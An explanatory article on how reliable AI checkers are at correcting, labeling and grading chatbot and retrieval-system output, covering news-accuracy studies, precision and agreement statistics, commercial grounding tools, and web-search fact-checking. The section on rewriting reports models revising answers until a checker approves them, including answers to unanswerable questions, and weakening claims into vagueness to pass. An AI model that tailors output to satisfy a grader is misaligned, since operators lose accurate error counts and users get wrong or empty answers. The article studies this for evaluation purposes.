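# Reliability of AI-Written Corrections and Labels on the Output of AI Products

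## What AI-written corrections and labels are, and how their reliability is measured

An AI-written correction or label is an AI system's verdict on whether a piece of content is accurate, in a form that a company can act on or show to its users. Companies that run chatbots, search engines and social networks use these verdicts to correct or flag false statements, and to estimate how often their products make them. A *checker* is the AI system that gives the verdict, and *model output* is text, an image or a video that an AI system made and that a user of a product sees. Checkers also judge things that people wrote, notably posts on the social network X, where the largest field evidence on their reliability comes from.

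An answer that ChatGPT gave on 28 May 2025 illustrates the choices. Staff at the Finnish broadcaster Yle had asked, in Swedish, who the Pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died five weeks earlier; Leo XIV had already succeeded him. The example comes from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. A checker that spotted the mistake could do four things with it:

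- write a *correction*, which replaces or contradicts the sentence and names Leo XIV (after a silent replacement, the user may never know there was a first version);
- attach a *context note*, a short sourced text beside the answer explaining that Francis died on 21 April and who followed him;
- attach a *warning label*, such as "this answer may be out of date", with no full explanation;
- record an *audit label*, a verdict of "wrong" that goes into the operator's statistics and that the user never sees. A checker that does this job is a *grader*.

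The choice matters most when the checker is wrong. Suppose ChatGPT had correctly named Leo as pope, but the checker's knowledge stopped in March 2025, when Francis was still pope. A silent rewrite would make the correct answer wrong by replacing Leo with Francis. A context note would do less damage, since the reader could see both versions and open the source, while an audit label would mislead only the operator. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found this kind of failure when it tested AI checkers on real and fabricated academic references. Most of the language models flagged too many papers that had appeared after their training data ended.

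Operators want AI to do this work largely because people are slow and expensive. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators check claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. This cost about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 for an average answer, which contained eleven claims. The EBU and BBC needed 271 journalists to assess about 3,000 answers, and by the time they published, OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Users would benefit from the help too. A third of Americans who get news from chatbots told Pew Research Center that they find it hard to tell what is true there.

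### The BBC and EBU study

For the study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common news questions in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, or 81% when minor problems were included. For accuracy, "significant" meant that the error could materially mislead a reader. The most common significant problems were with sourcing (31% of answers), accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

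The 45% is a share of whole answers, so one badly sourced sentence is enough for a long answer to count. The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, since they were judging how other companies' products treat their journalism. Their prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own sites where possible. Project teams re-checked the significant problems that journalists had marked, which removes unfair marks but does little to find problems the journalists overlooked.

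No newer edition of the study seems to have followed. The EBU (2025) announced that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures. The best evidence of a trend is in the study. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later.

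More recently, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues gave six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC reporting in February 2026 (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The best chatbots scored above 90% on multiple choice, but lost 11–13% when they had to answer in their own words. These were narrow factual questions with one right answer, so the scores can't be used to update the 45% figure, which also covers sourcing, context and tone.

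### Counting a checker's mistakes

To measure a checker, researchers usually break answers into single claims and compare its verdict on each with the truth. It can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a correct statement that the checker marks as wrong, and a *miss* is a wrong statement that it lets pass. Three ratios follow:

- sensitivity = wrong statements caught ÷ all wrong statements
- specificity = correct statements passed ÷ all correct statements
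- precision = wrong statements caught ÷ all statements flagged

Sensitivity measures how well the checker handles wrong statements, and specificity measures how well it handles correct ones. Precision is the share of the flags a user or moderator sees that are right, and it depends heavily on how many statements were wrong to begin with.

If 5% of 1,000 claims are wrong, a checker with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will catch 45 of the 50 wrong claims and miss 5. It will pass 855 of the 950 correct claims and wrongly flag the other 95. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, will be right. This share is low because there are nineteen times as many correct claims as wrong ones, not because the checker is unusually bad.

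| Share of claims that are wrong | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 180 | 20 | 80 | 69% |

In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are wrong:

precision = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

All three rows have rough counterparts in real model output. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading chatbots on about 3,100 political and news prompts. A checker built by the researchers' company, Forum AI, marked between 0.85% (GPT-5.5) and 4.3% (Claude Opus 4.7) of claims as false. Because long answers contain many claims, 41% of Claude's answers had at least one that the checker marked false. In the Japanese data of Niwa and colleagues, which came mostly from older models, about 21% of the claims that annotators could settle were wrong.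 So a checker that seems reliable on such data could be wrong in most of its flags on a newer chatbot's output.

Reference checkers also have low precision when faulty references are rare. GPT-5.1, without access to a database, caught 84% of the faulty references that Kim and colleagues gave it but also flagged 41% of the valid ones. If 2% of references in a real batch were faulty, about 4% of its flags would be correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 5% of valid references, which would raise precision to about 16%, but it caught fewer than half of the faulty ones.

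A detector with high precision can still miss many errors. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), an automatic detector of errors in AI-written financial text had a precision of 95% on one class of numerical error but missed 47% of the cases that human judges had confirmed. On more obvious errors, the same system missed almost none but gave false alarms on 13% of the cases without such errors, mostly because a correct figure appeared in a format, such as "$X million", that the matching rule did not cover. The comparison used only 50 samples.

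Even a checker's sensitivity and specificity vary with the claims it is given, so they can't be measured once and reused everywhere. Wilde and colleagues deliberately filled 20% of their test set with unsupported claims, and their published averages imply that the checker caught about three-quarters of these and passed about three-quarters of the true ones. If it had also wrongly flagged a quarter of the true claims in ordinary answers, it would have flagged at least a quarter of all claims there, but it flagged under 5%. The test claims must therefore have been much harder than everyday ones. To know how a checker behaves on live traffic, an operator has to test it on a sample of that traffic. Anyone estimating a true error rate from a faulty grader's counts has to test the grader in the same way.

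### Human judgement as the standard

Calculating any of these ratios requires knowing which statements are wrong. In practice, a person makes that judgment, and another person might judge differently. Researchers therefore report *agreement*, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict, for pairs of humans and for a human paired with a machine.

Raw agreement flatters judges when one verdict is much more common than the other. In the 5% example, a useless checker that passed every claim would agree with the truth 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

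kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The useless checker scores 0. The 90%/90% checker agrees with the truth on 900 of the 1,000 claims. It flags 14% of them and 5% are really wrong, so chance agreement is 0.14 × 0.05 + 0.86 × 0.95, or 82.4%, and kappa is 0.43. If 20% of claims are wrong, agreement is still 90% but kappa rises to 0.72. Kappa therefore also depends on the base rate, and a low value can mean either that the judges are poor or that one label is much more common than the other. In an extreme case from *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), human annotators agreed on 73% of the AI-written claims they judged about the arts and humanities, but kappa was just 0.06.

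Experts also disagree with one another. Wilde and colleagues had fact-checking specialists judge claims from chatbot answers about politics and news, and their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two judges. On the simpler task of sorting cited sources into types, experts reached 0.83. Most of the disagreement over claims was about how strict to be, rather than about the facts. For example, one claim held that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and reasonable people can differ over how many states must say so to justify "most". Professional fact-checkers also disagree about real social media posts.

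Some of this disagreement comes from the search for evidence. Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators 50 claims, each with the passage behind its original verdict, and all three sets of labels matched on 94% of the claims. That is raw agreement on a small sample, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.39, but it makes sense that people agree more when they all read the same passage. These annotators could also choose "not enough information", which they did for 29% of claims, whereas the Forum AI experts were told to mark unclear cases as true. The same unverifiable sentence would therefore be labeled "true" in one study and "not enough information" in the other.

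Because people disagree about labels, a machine's agreement with people should be compared with how well people agree with each other on the same items. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified how chatbots respond when users dispute a claim. An AI judge and a human reached a kappa of 0.52 on what happened to the claim, and two humans reached 0.54. In *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), GPT-4o had mixed results as a judge of short AI answers. On one set of questions, it agreed with the two human annotators on 93% and 91% of answers, while they agreed with each other on 91%. On another set, the humans agreed with each other on 96%, but GPT-4o agreed with them on only 84% and 83%. Marking the exact location of errors is harder for both people and models. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), the errors that two groups of people marked in AI-written summaries overlapped little,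 and no model reached even that level of agreement.

Agreement with humans is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, though. If people often disagree with each other, a machine can agree with them as often as they do with each other and still make many mistakes. Agreement can also come from shared evidence. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* warns that its annotators worked mainly from web snippets retrieved by one of the automatic checkers, which may have made their verdicts more like that checker's. Sometimes the machine is right and the first human verdict is wrong. A senior fact-checker at Forum AI reviewed more than 200 claims that the company's checker had flagged and its experts had passed, and found that 60% of the flags were correct or at least arguable. The review did not cover claims that the experts had flagged and the checker had passed, so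 it could only raise the checker's measured accuracy.

### Accurate, supported, helpful

Studies of checkers measure three different things, and a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the others. A statement is *accurate* if it matches the facts at the relevant date. It is *supported* if its source documents back it up, which engineers call *grounding*. A note or correction is *helpful* if its readers judge it to be.

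Claims that match their cited source but are inaccurate are easy to find. When the BBC's testers asked Copilot about bird flu in 2025, it said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. A checker that compared the sentence with that article alone would probably pass it. Accurate answers can also be poorly sourced. Journalists in the EBU study found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, by far the worst result of the four assistants. On factual accuracy, excluding quotations, Gemini had the fewest answers with significant problems, about 14%, against 20% for ChatGPT. Wilde and colleagues saw a similar split a year later with newer models, where Claude cited the best sources and GPT-5.5 made the fewest false claims.

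Helpfulness matters most on X, whose Community Notes system lets contributors write context notes on posts and rate each other's notes. A note needs the status *rated helpful* before all users see it. Raters may well reward accuracy, but they can also reject a true note because it is badly written or irrelevant. Relevance is also an issue for chatbot answers, since only a quarter of the claims in the Japanese answers directly addressed the user's question. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested as checkers were less accurate at checking those claims than the supplementary ones.

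## Checking and rewriting an answer against the documents it was based on

Many AI products answer from a fixed set of documents. A shop's support assistant, for example, works from the returns policy, and a summariser works from a single article. A checker for such a product tests only whether those documents support the answer. It doesn't judge whether the answer is true or search the web for other evidence.

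Suppose the returns policy reads: "Customers may return unworn items for a full refund within 30 days of delivery." A customer asks about some shoes, and the assistant replies: "Thanks for your message. You can return unworn shoes for a full refund within 60 days of delivery." A typical checker handles this in four steps:

1. It splits the answer into statements. The thank-you makes no factual claim, so only the second sentence needs a check.
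2. It matches each statement to the passages that bear on it, here the policy's sentence on refunds.
3. It decides whether those passages support the statement. Everything matches except the 60 days, so the statement fails.
4. It passes on the verdict. Depending on the operator's settings, the product then flags the sentence, blocks the answer or has a model rewrite it.

Tools differ in how finely they split an answer into claims. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a tool that treats each sentence as one claim, so a partly wrong sentence fails as a whole. A finer split would separate "the shoes must be unworn", "the refund is full" and "the limit is 60 days". Only the last claim would fail, and a rewriter would know what to change.

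A good rewrite changes 60 to 30 and nothing else. But the assistant might instead have told a customer whose shoes came on 1 March, "You have until 31 March to send them back, and you'll get all your money." This is a fair reading of the policy, but the policy doesn't mention any date in March, so a checker has to count the days to confirm it. A strict checker may wrongly flag the sentence, and the rewrite would then replace a specific answer with a vaguer one.

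The document can also be wrong. If the shop had extended its limit to 60 days but nobody had updated the file that the checker uses, the assistant's first answer would have been correct. Rewriting it to match the document would make it false, and some customers would give up on refunds they were owed.

In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the documentation for a commercial checker, a user asks for the current interest rate and the assistant answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and the tool's expected correction is "The interest rate is 4.5%." The rewrite fixes the number but drops the date, which was the only sign that the number might be old. Microsoft advises operators to keep their sources accurate and up to date. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports that when Microsoft announced the feature,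 it stressed that the tool did not guarantee perfect results.

### What the commercial tools return

Google's tool returns a support score between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of the answer's statements that the documents support, and cites the supporting passages. In one of Google Cloud's examples, the answer "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" scores 0.54. The second sentence gets no citation, even though Winslet was in the film. Google says the check takes less than half a second, fast enough to run on every chatbot reply.

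Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a similar check. It gives each answer separate scores for grounding and for relevance to the question, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. An assistant that correctly quoted the shop's delivery charges to someone asking about refunds would score high for grounding and low for relevance. The operator sets a minimum for each score, and the tool can block any answer that falls below either one.

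The default version of Amazon's check would probably mark down the 31 March answer. It lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, "including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing". A newer version allows for reasoning and, according to AWS, scores differently worded answers with the same meaning more consistently. The same answer can get different scores in the two versions, so AWS tells operators who switch to retest their thresholds on their own data.

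Microsoft's checker has a fast mode, which returns a yes-or-no verdict, and a slower one that also explains what is unsupported. The rewriting feature, which Microsoft still labels a preview, returns corrected text. None of the documentation pages from Google, AWS and Microsoft reports how often the tool is right.

Vectara, a company that sells systems for answering questions from documents, offers a detector and a corrector. According to Vectara's *Hallucination correction*, the corrector returns a version with the fewest changes needed and explains each change. If it finds no error, it returns the original. The company's technical reference, *Corrects hallucinations in generated text based on source documents*, warns developers that the corrector returns an empty string if it finds no support for any of the text. An assistant that displayed the result without checking it would send the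 customer a blank message.

Vectara reports that its corrector improves scores "by a great margin" on a set of public benchmarks. According to Vectara's *HCMBench*, the scores come from a majority vote of three automatic checkers, one of which is Vectara's own detector. People did not judge the rewrites, so the result provides little evidence about errors that all three checkers tend to miss.

The company has published less favorable results for the detector. Its researchers and colleagues from the University of Waterloo and elsewhere compared the open version with human labels on four sets of AI-written summaries (Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). It averaged 66% *balanced accuracy* (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) when judging whole summaries, compared with 50% for guessing.

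### Amazon's 99% figure

Amazon's other checker, Automated Reasoning checks, uses formal logic. Language models first turn the policy into a set of rules, which staff can review. Several models then translate each answer into the same logical terms, and a *solver*, a program that works out what follows from a set of rules, compares the translated answer with the policy's rules.

Under the shop's policy, "you can get a refund on day 45" would be invalid because it contradicts the rules. "You can get a refund for unworn shoes on day 20" would be valid. "You can get a refund on day 20" would be neither, because it omits the condition that the shoes be unworn. For such answers, the tool returns one scenario in which the claim holds and one in which it fails. It doesn't block or rewrite answers itself, and a "valid" result covers only what the rules capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning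 checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that a student's plan to submit homework late with a fake doctor's note might pass if no rule deals with fake notes.

Logic helps most when rules interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), AWS's research paper on the tool, describes a park with discounts, fees and prepaid credit. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to get in, and a chatbot answers no. That is wrong, because buying $15 of credit for $9 brings the total down to $35.34. Two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer, but the solver found the exception.

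At the tool's launch, AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" (AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025)). The announcement does not explain how AWS measured this. The closest figure in the research paper is 99.4% for what it calls soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

By this measure, a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also report how many correct answers each checker approved. They used 563 answers to questions about policy documents. They started from human-annotated answers and made most of the wrong ones by removing or contradicting conditions. They tested each answer three times.

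| Checker | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Three language models, all agreeing | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for consistency across repeated answers | 21.1% | 86.3% |
| MiniCheck, a specialised grounding checker | 34.9% | 84.4% |

Amazon's tool caught 98% of the wrong answers but failed to approve 85% of the correct ones, and its overall accuracy was 42%. AWS's researchers argue that this is the right trade-off for banks or insurers, where a wrong approval does real harm and staff can handle an unapproved answer. A shop's refund desk would have to send most correct answers for revision or review. The tool is also slower than Google's check, taking an average of 5 to 15 seconds per answer.

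On Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human review of the rules raised the share of correct answers the tool approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. However, only 18 of the 62 test answers were wrong, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%. The review also found a false alarm similar to those a shop would face. The chatbot had correctly said that a passenger who was denied boarding could get a refund. The tool rejected this because the policy opens with a broad rule against refunds for people who didn't travel, and the automatic translation had not connected that rule with an exception listed further down.

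### How well checkers match human labels

Most operators will choose a checker by its overall score, but checkers with similar scores can flag very different claims. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared five checkers with human labels of whether a source document fully supported each claim. They used 11 datasets of summaries, answers and other claims, most of them AI-written. Two of the checkers, GPT-4-turbo and a smaller model called Bespoke-MiniCheck, had almost the same balanced accuracy, 76% and 77%. Yet on 5 of the 14 subsets they analysed, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of these two checkers were flagged by both.

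GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck made different kinds of mistakes. On a set of expert questions, GPT-4-turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse, with the same average. A shop that minded false alarms more than misses would want GPT-4-turbo, while a hospital more worried about misses might want Bespoke-MiniCheck.

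These differences also affect estimates of a product's error rate. On summaries of dialogues, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by as much as 13 points compared with human labels, while two smaller checkers overestimated it. GPT-4-turbo's largest underestimate of the share of faulty summaries was 30 points, since a faulty summary can pass as correct if the checker misses an unsupported claim. On RAGTruth, a widely used collection of answers from GPT-4 and its contemporaries, all five checkers overestimated the error rate. An operator therefore can't correct a checker's count by a standard amount. Godbole and Jia got better estimates by adjusting the checker's threshold on a sample that people had labelled.

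Their analysis found that the checkers relied heavily on overlap between the words of the claim and those of the source. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source, such as "within 60 days of delivery" in the refund example. They were also more likely to wrongly flag supported claims that used different words, like the 31 March answer. Checkers that read a long document in pieces could also miss support spread across several pieces. If the 30-day limit is on page 1 and an exception for sale items is on page 9, no single piece supports a sentence that combines the two.

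The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are probably more accurate. Giving a checker examples can also improve it. Tamber and colleagues tested a method called FaithJudge, which shows the judge other answers about the same document, with the errors that people had marked in them. They used 75 articles, each summarized by ten different models, and the AI judged each summary using the other nine and their human annotations as examples. OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84% this way, against 69% at best without the examples.

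FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 summaries with clear errors and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean ones. The comparison was hard because earlier checkers had often disagreed on these articles. But the 84% leaves out 151 summaries that annotators considered borderline. Of these, 84 contained true background information that wasn't in the article, as if the shop's assistant had added that 30 days is a little over four weeks. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 and passed the other 50, so users would see harmless additions treated inconsistently.

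FaithJudge also needs human annotations for every document it covers. That rules it out for summaries of breaking news, but a shop that gets thousands of questions about one returns policy could build a set of annotated answers fairly cheaply.

Some answers are harder to check because the document doesn't settle them. Cresta, which makes software for call centres, has an AI product that explains customer calls with claims such as "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage". *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two Cresta annotators judged such claims without guidance, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.28. The company then wrote a procedure that had annotators break each claim into parts and look for evidence for each part, which raised kappa to 0.58.

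It reached 0.82 only after the team removed 84 claims on which people could reasonably disagree, such as whether a customer who said "I'm concerned" was frustrated. On the remaining 410 claims, OpenAI's o1 achieved a mean F1 of 0.86 with a prompt based on the same procedure. (F1 combines precision and sensitivity in one score, with a maximum of 1.) The published conversations are synthetic, though modelled on real ones. A live product would also produce claims like the 84 that were removed, and a checker's verdict on whether a customer was frustrated would be only one of several reasonable opinions.

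### Errors that rewriting adds

Rewriting usually runs in a loop where the checker rejects an answer, a model revises it using the checker's feedback, and the checker tests the new version. With Amazon's logic tool, three rounds raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46% on real policies from six businesses. Most of the gain came from answers that had left out a condition, which the model could fix by adding a phrase such as "provided the shoes are unworn".

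The checker's final approval is weak evidence that the rewrite is right, because the model has been revising the text to get that approval. An and colleagues ran the same loop with other checkers. One of them, based on Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, approved every answer by the tenth round, but a panel of three language models rejected 46% of those answers. That figure probably overstates the problem, since the table above shows the panel rejecting many correct answers. Fourteen questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the documents provided a cleaner test. The FACTS-based checker eventually approved answers to all 14, and Amazon's tool approved an answer to one.

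*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit of AI answers to questions about heart treatment, provides the most useful count of errors added by correction. The first drafts contained 284 confirmed errors. After checking and rewriting, 49 errors remained, in 32 of 1,920 final answers (1.7%). Of these, 26 were original errors the system had not fixed, and 17 were new errors introduced by the corrections. The study reports a roughly tenfold improvement, which fits the 26 unfixed errors, but the reduction is closer to sixfold if all 49 are counted.

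Rewriting did far more good than harm here, introducing about one new error for every 17 in the first drafts. Some of the harm began with the checker. In 15 cases, it rejected a correct claim and the rewrite turned it into an error. In another 11, the claim was medically defensible but absent from the guidelines, and the model weakened it until the checker accepted it. The equivalent at the shop would be "you may be able to return some items for a limited time", which doesn't contradict any policy but is too vague to help a customer. An evaluation of first drafts alone would miss all of these effects.

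Other systems seem to edit much more than they need to. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) ran a repair system on RAGTruth answers and found that it changed 83.5% of the 176 answers that human annotators had marked as clean. If the annotators were right, nearly all of these edits were harmful or unnecessary. But three AI judges each found fault with between 74% and 98% of these answers before any repair, and the study could not establish whether the annotators or the judges were right.

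The human labels miss some errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compared them with a revised set and found 676 answers marked as faulty there that the original annotators had passed. In one clear error, the source reported 100 people ill (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". However, more than half of the newly marked passages were generalisations or inferences, where the verdict depends on how strict the annotator is. Some of the repair system's edits to "clean" answers were therefore probably justified, but nobody has shown how many.

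Unnecessary edits are easier to measure on text known to be free of errors. *CLFEC* (2026) tested models that correct both language and facts in Chinese professional writing, rather than in chatbot answers. On error-free passages, DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.15 edits per 100 characters when using one method of looking up reference material. Kimi-K2.5 made 0.68 with that method and 0.30 with another. Many of these edits may be harmless rewording, since the task includes grammar and style, but each could change a correct number or condition.

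## Checking claims against the open web, and how often the verdicts match human fact-checkers

When an answer comes without a source document, a checker has to find its own evidence, usually with a search engine. General-purpose chatbots need this kind of checker because users can ask them about anything. OpenAI counts errors in ChatGPT's answers with a grader that searches the web, and some AI systems that write Community Notes work similarly. The most public example is Grok, the chatbot on X, which users tag under other people's posts to ask whether the posts are true.

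Researchers worked out the basic method between 2022 and 2024. RARR searched the web for evidence about a model's answer and edited the answer to agree with that evidence. FActScore split AI-written biographies into short claims and compared each one with Wikipedia. SAFE checked claims with Google searches instead. Later checkers mostly combine these ideas in seven steps: extract the claims, make each one understandable on its own, choose which to check, search, weigh the sources, give a verdict, and explain it.

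### From a sentence to a verdict

To test AI fact-checkers, Yao, Sun and Xue had language models write news stories from prompts with deliberate mistakes (*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, 2025). One prompt gave the date of the 2024 Australian Open women's tennis final as 20 January, a week too early. A story written from this prompt might read, "Sabalenka was in superb form. She beat Zheng 6-3, 6-2 on January 20."

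The checker first extracts the claims (the result, the score and the date) and drops the opinion. If a sentence is ambiguous, the checker may pick the wrong reading and check a claim the writer didn't make. For example, "The plan cuts the tax by 10%" could mean a tenth of the tax or ten percentage points. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a Microsoft Research tool that extracts a claim only when one reading is clearly the most likely. That should prevent some false alarms, though any errors in the sentences it skips go unchecked.

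"She beat Zheng" is a poor search query, so the checker rewrites it as "Aryna Sabalenka beat Zheng Qinwen in the 2024 Australian Open women's final." A wrong guess in the rewrite creates a new error. If the rewrite names the 2023 final, in which Sabalenka beat Elena Rybakina, a correct sentence will fail the check.

Long answers contain too many claims to check them all. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) instructs its checker, which scores AI-written research reports, to focus on core claims about things like numbers, dates and people instead of verifying every sentence. The score therefore does not reflect errors in the skipped sentences. The core claims may also be harder to judge, as Niwa and colleagues found.

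A search can return nothing, or pages about something else. There are thousands of reports about the Australian Open final, but a free party in a suburban park may be mentioned only in one post on a town website. A search for a false claim can also return pages that repeat it.

The checker then has to weigh its sources, which often conflict. *CoVer* (2026), a proposal for claim verification, focuses on resolving such conflicts. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) tested how the length of the material and the position of the relevant passage affect accuracy, and concluded that access to evidence is not enough if the prompt arranges it badly. Language models tend to overlook the middle of a long input, so the same pages in a different order could produce a different verdict.

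The verdict also depends on the grading rules. The tennis sentence has the right winner and score but the wrong date. *DeepResearchEval* counts any statement that mixes accurate and inaccurate content as "Wrong". Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, told an AI checker to judge only a post's central claim and to allow loose wording and rounded figures. The tennis sentence would probably pass under that rule. Splitting the sentence into three claims avoids this problem, but many posts mislead through what they imply, and splitting them won't isolate the implication.

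Explanations are the weakest part of the output. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), a paper from the organisers of a yearly fact-checking competition, reports that AI-written fact-check articles are much worse than those written by experts, mainly because the models fail to build a coherent argument from the evidence. If the explanation is muddled, a user has no good way to tell that a correct verdict is correct.

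### Checks of AI-written text

Yao and colleagues, at Brandeis University, generated 92 stories with GPT-4o and GLM-4, a Chinese model. They split the stories by hand into 1,337 claims, asked the models to judge them, and researched the claims on the web themselves to establish the truth. On the 697 claims from GPT-4o's own stories, adding Google results cut the share that GPT-4o left unassessed from 45% to 16%, but raised the share it judged wrongly from 4.7% to 13%.

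The overall figures hide a large difference between true and false claims:

| GPT-4o's verdict | True claims, no search | True claims, with search | False claims, no search | False claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87% | 68% | 39% | 72% |
| Wrong | 2% | 15% | 5% | 13% |
| None | 11% | 18% | 56% | 16% |

Search made the checker much better on false claims but worse on true ones. The total improved because three-quarters of the claims in these stories were false, a far higher share than in normal chatbot answers. If 5% of claims were false, the rates in the table imply that search would nearly double the share of false claims caught but cut precision from about 46% to 21%. The 46% is uncertain because it rests on only four false alarms, but it is clear enough that most of the extra flags would fall on correct sentences.

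Of the 92 wrong verdicts, 55 came from irrelevant search results, 27 from bad reasoning and 10 from a lack of results. Google found nothing for 114 claims, yet GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them and was usually right. Yao and colleagues suspect that the empty list of results led it to guess "false". That guess is usually right when most claims are false, but with ordinary text it would flag true claims merely because they are obscure.

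Without search, GPT-4o failed to give a correct and properly reasoned verdict on 39% of the claims from national or international stories and 80% of those from local ones. These failures include cases where it gave no verdict, which was the most common outcome. Invented local events are especially hard to check because they leave no trace that a checker could contradict. General knowledge rules out the volcanic eruption near Worcester, Massachusetts, that one story described, but a made-up road closure there would look the same as a real one that Google had missed.

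Models may also be worse at judging their own text, which would matter to a company that uses one model to both write and check. GPT-4o wrongly judged 4.7% of the claims from its own stories and 1.4% of those from GLM-4's. This evidence is weak because the difference was much smaller for GLM-4, 2.3% against 1.7%, and the two sets of stories contained different claims.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and received only the top few search snippets for each claim. A current checker can open the pages and search again when the first results are poor, which should prevent many of the errors caused by irrelevant results. But people had already done the first three steps for GPT-4o.

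*Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) reports 86% agreement between GPT-4o and three pharmacists, but it covers only one answer. GPT-4o had written that answer for an imagined 23-year-old who takes isotretinoin for acne and thinks she may be pregnant. The pharmacists found 16 claims in it and rated 13 true, 3 mostly true and none false. GPT-4o found 13 claims and rated them all true. A checker that approved everything would have scored as well, so the 86% can't show whether GPT-4o would catch an error.

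The answer did contain a dangerous contradiction. Isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects, and the pharmacists wanted the patient to stop taking it at once. One part of the answer told her to stop after a positive test, while the conclusion told her to stop immediately. When Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o in a separate prompt to look for contradictions, it missed this one.

Their second test was more informative. They gave GPT-4o 20 short medical statements, half of them false (for example, "Sumatriptan is used to treat dizziness and drowsiness"), and it agreed with the pharmacists on all 20. OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model, agreed on 19. The statements tested textbook knowledge and were written by people for the test. A perfect score on 20 items is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

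Experts also make mistakes when checking claims. In *DeepFact* (Huang and colleagues, 2026), specialists with PhD-level training judged claims from AI-written research reports. Working without help, they were right on 60.8% of the claims whose answers the researchers had already established. The researchers then let AI checkers challenge the recorded labels if they submitted evidence, and an auditor settled each dispute. After four rounds, the specialists' accuracy had risen to 90.9%.

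### Political claims that PolitiFact had already rated

Most large comparisons with professional fact-checkers use statements by politicians and other people, because the fact-checkers have published verdicts on thousands of them. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. Each model had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given, from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

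Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models working from memory alone scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for PolitiFact's six ratings. Random guessing would score at most 0.17. Reasoning at length before answering raised scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, and they often cited PolitiFact itself. Google's models rarely found useful sources.

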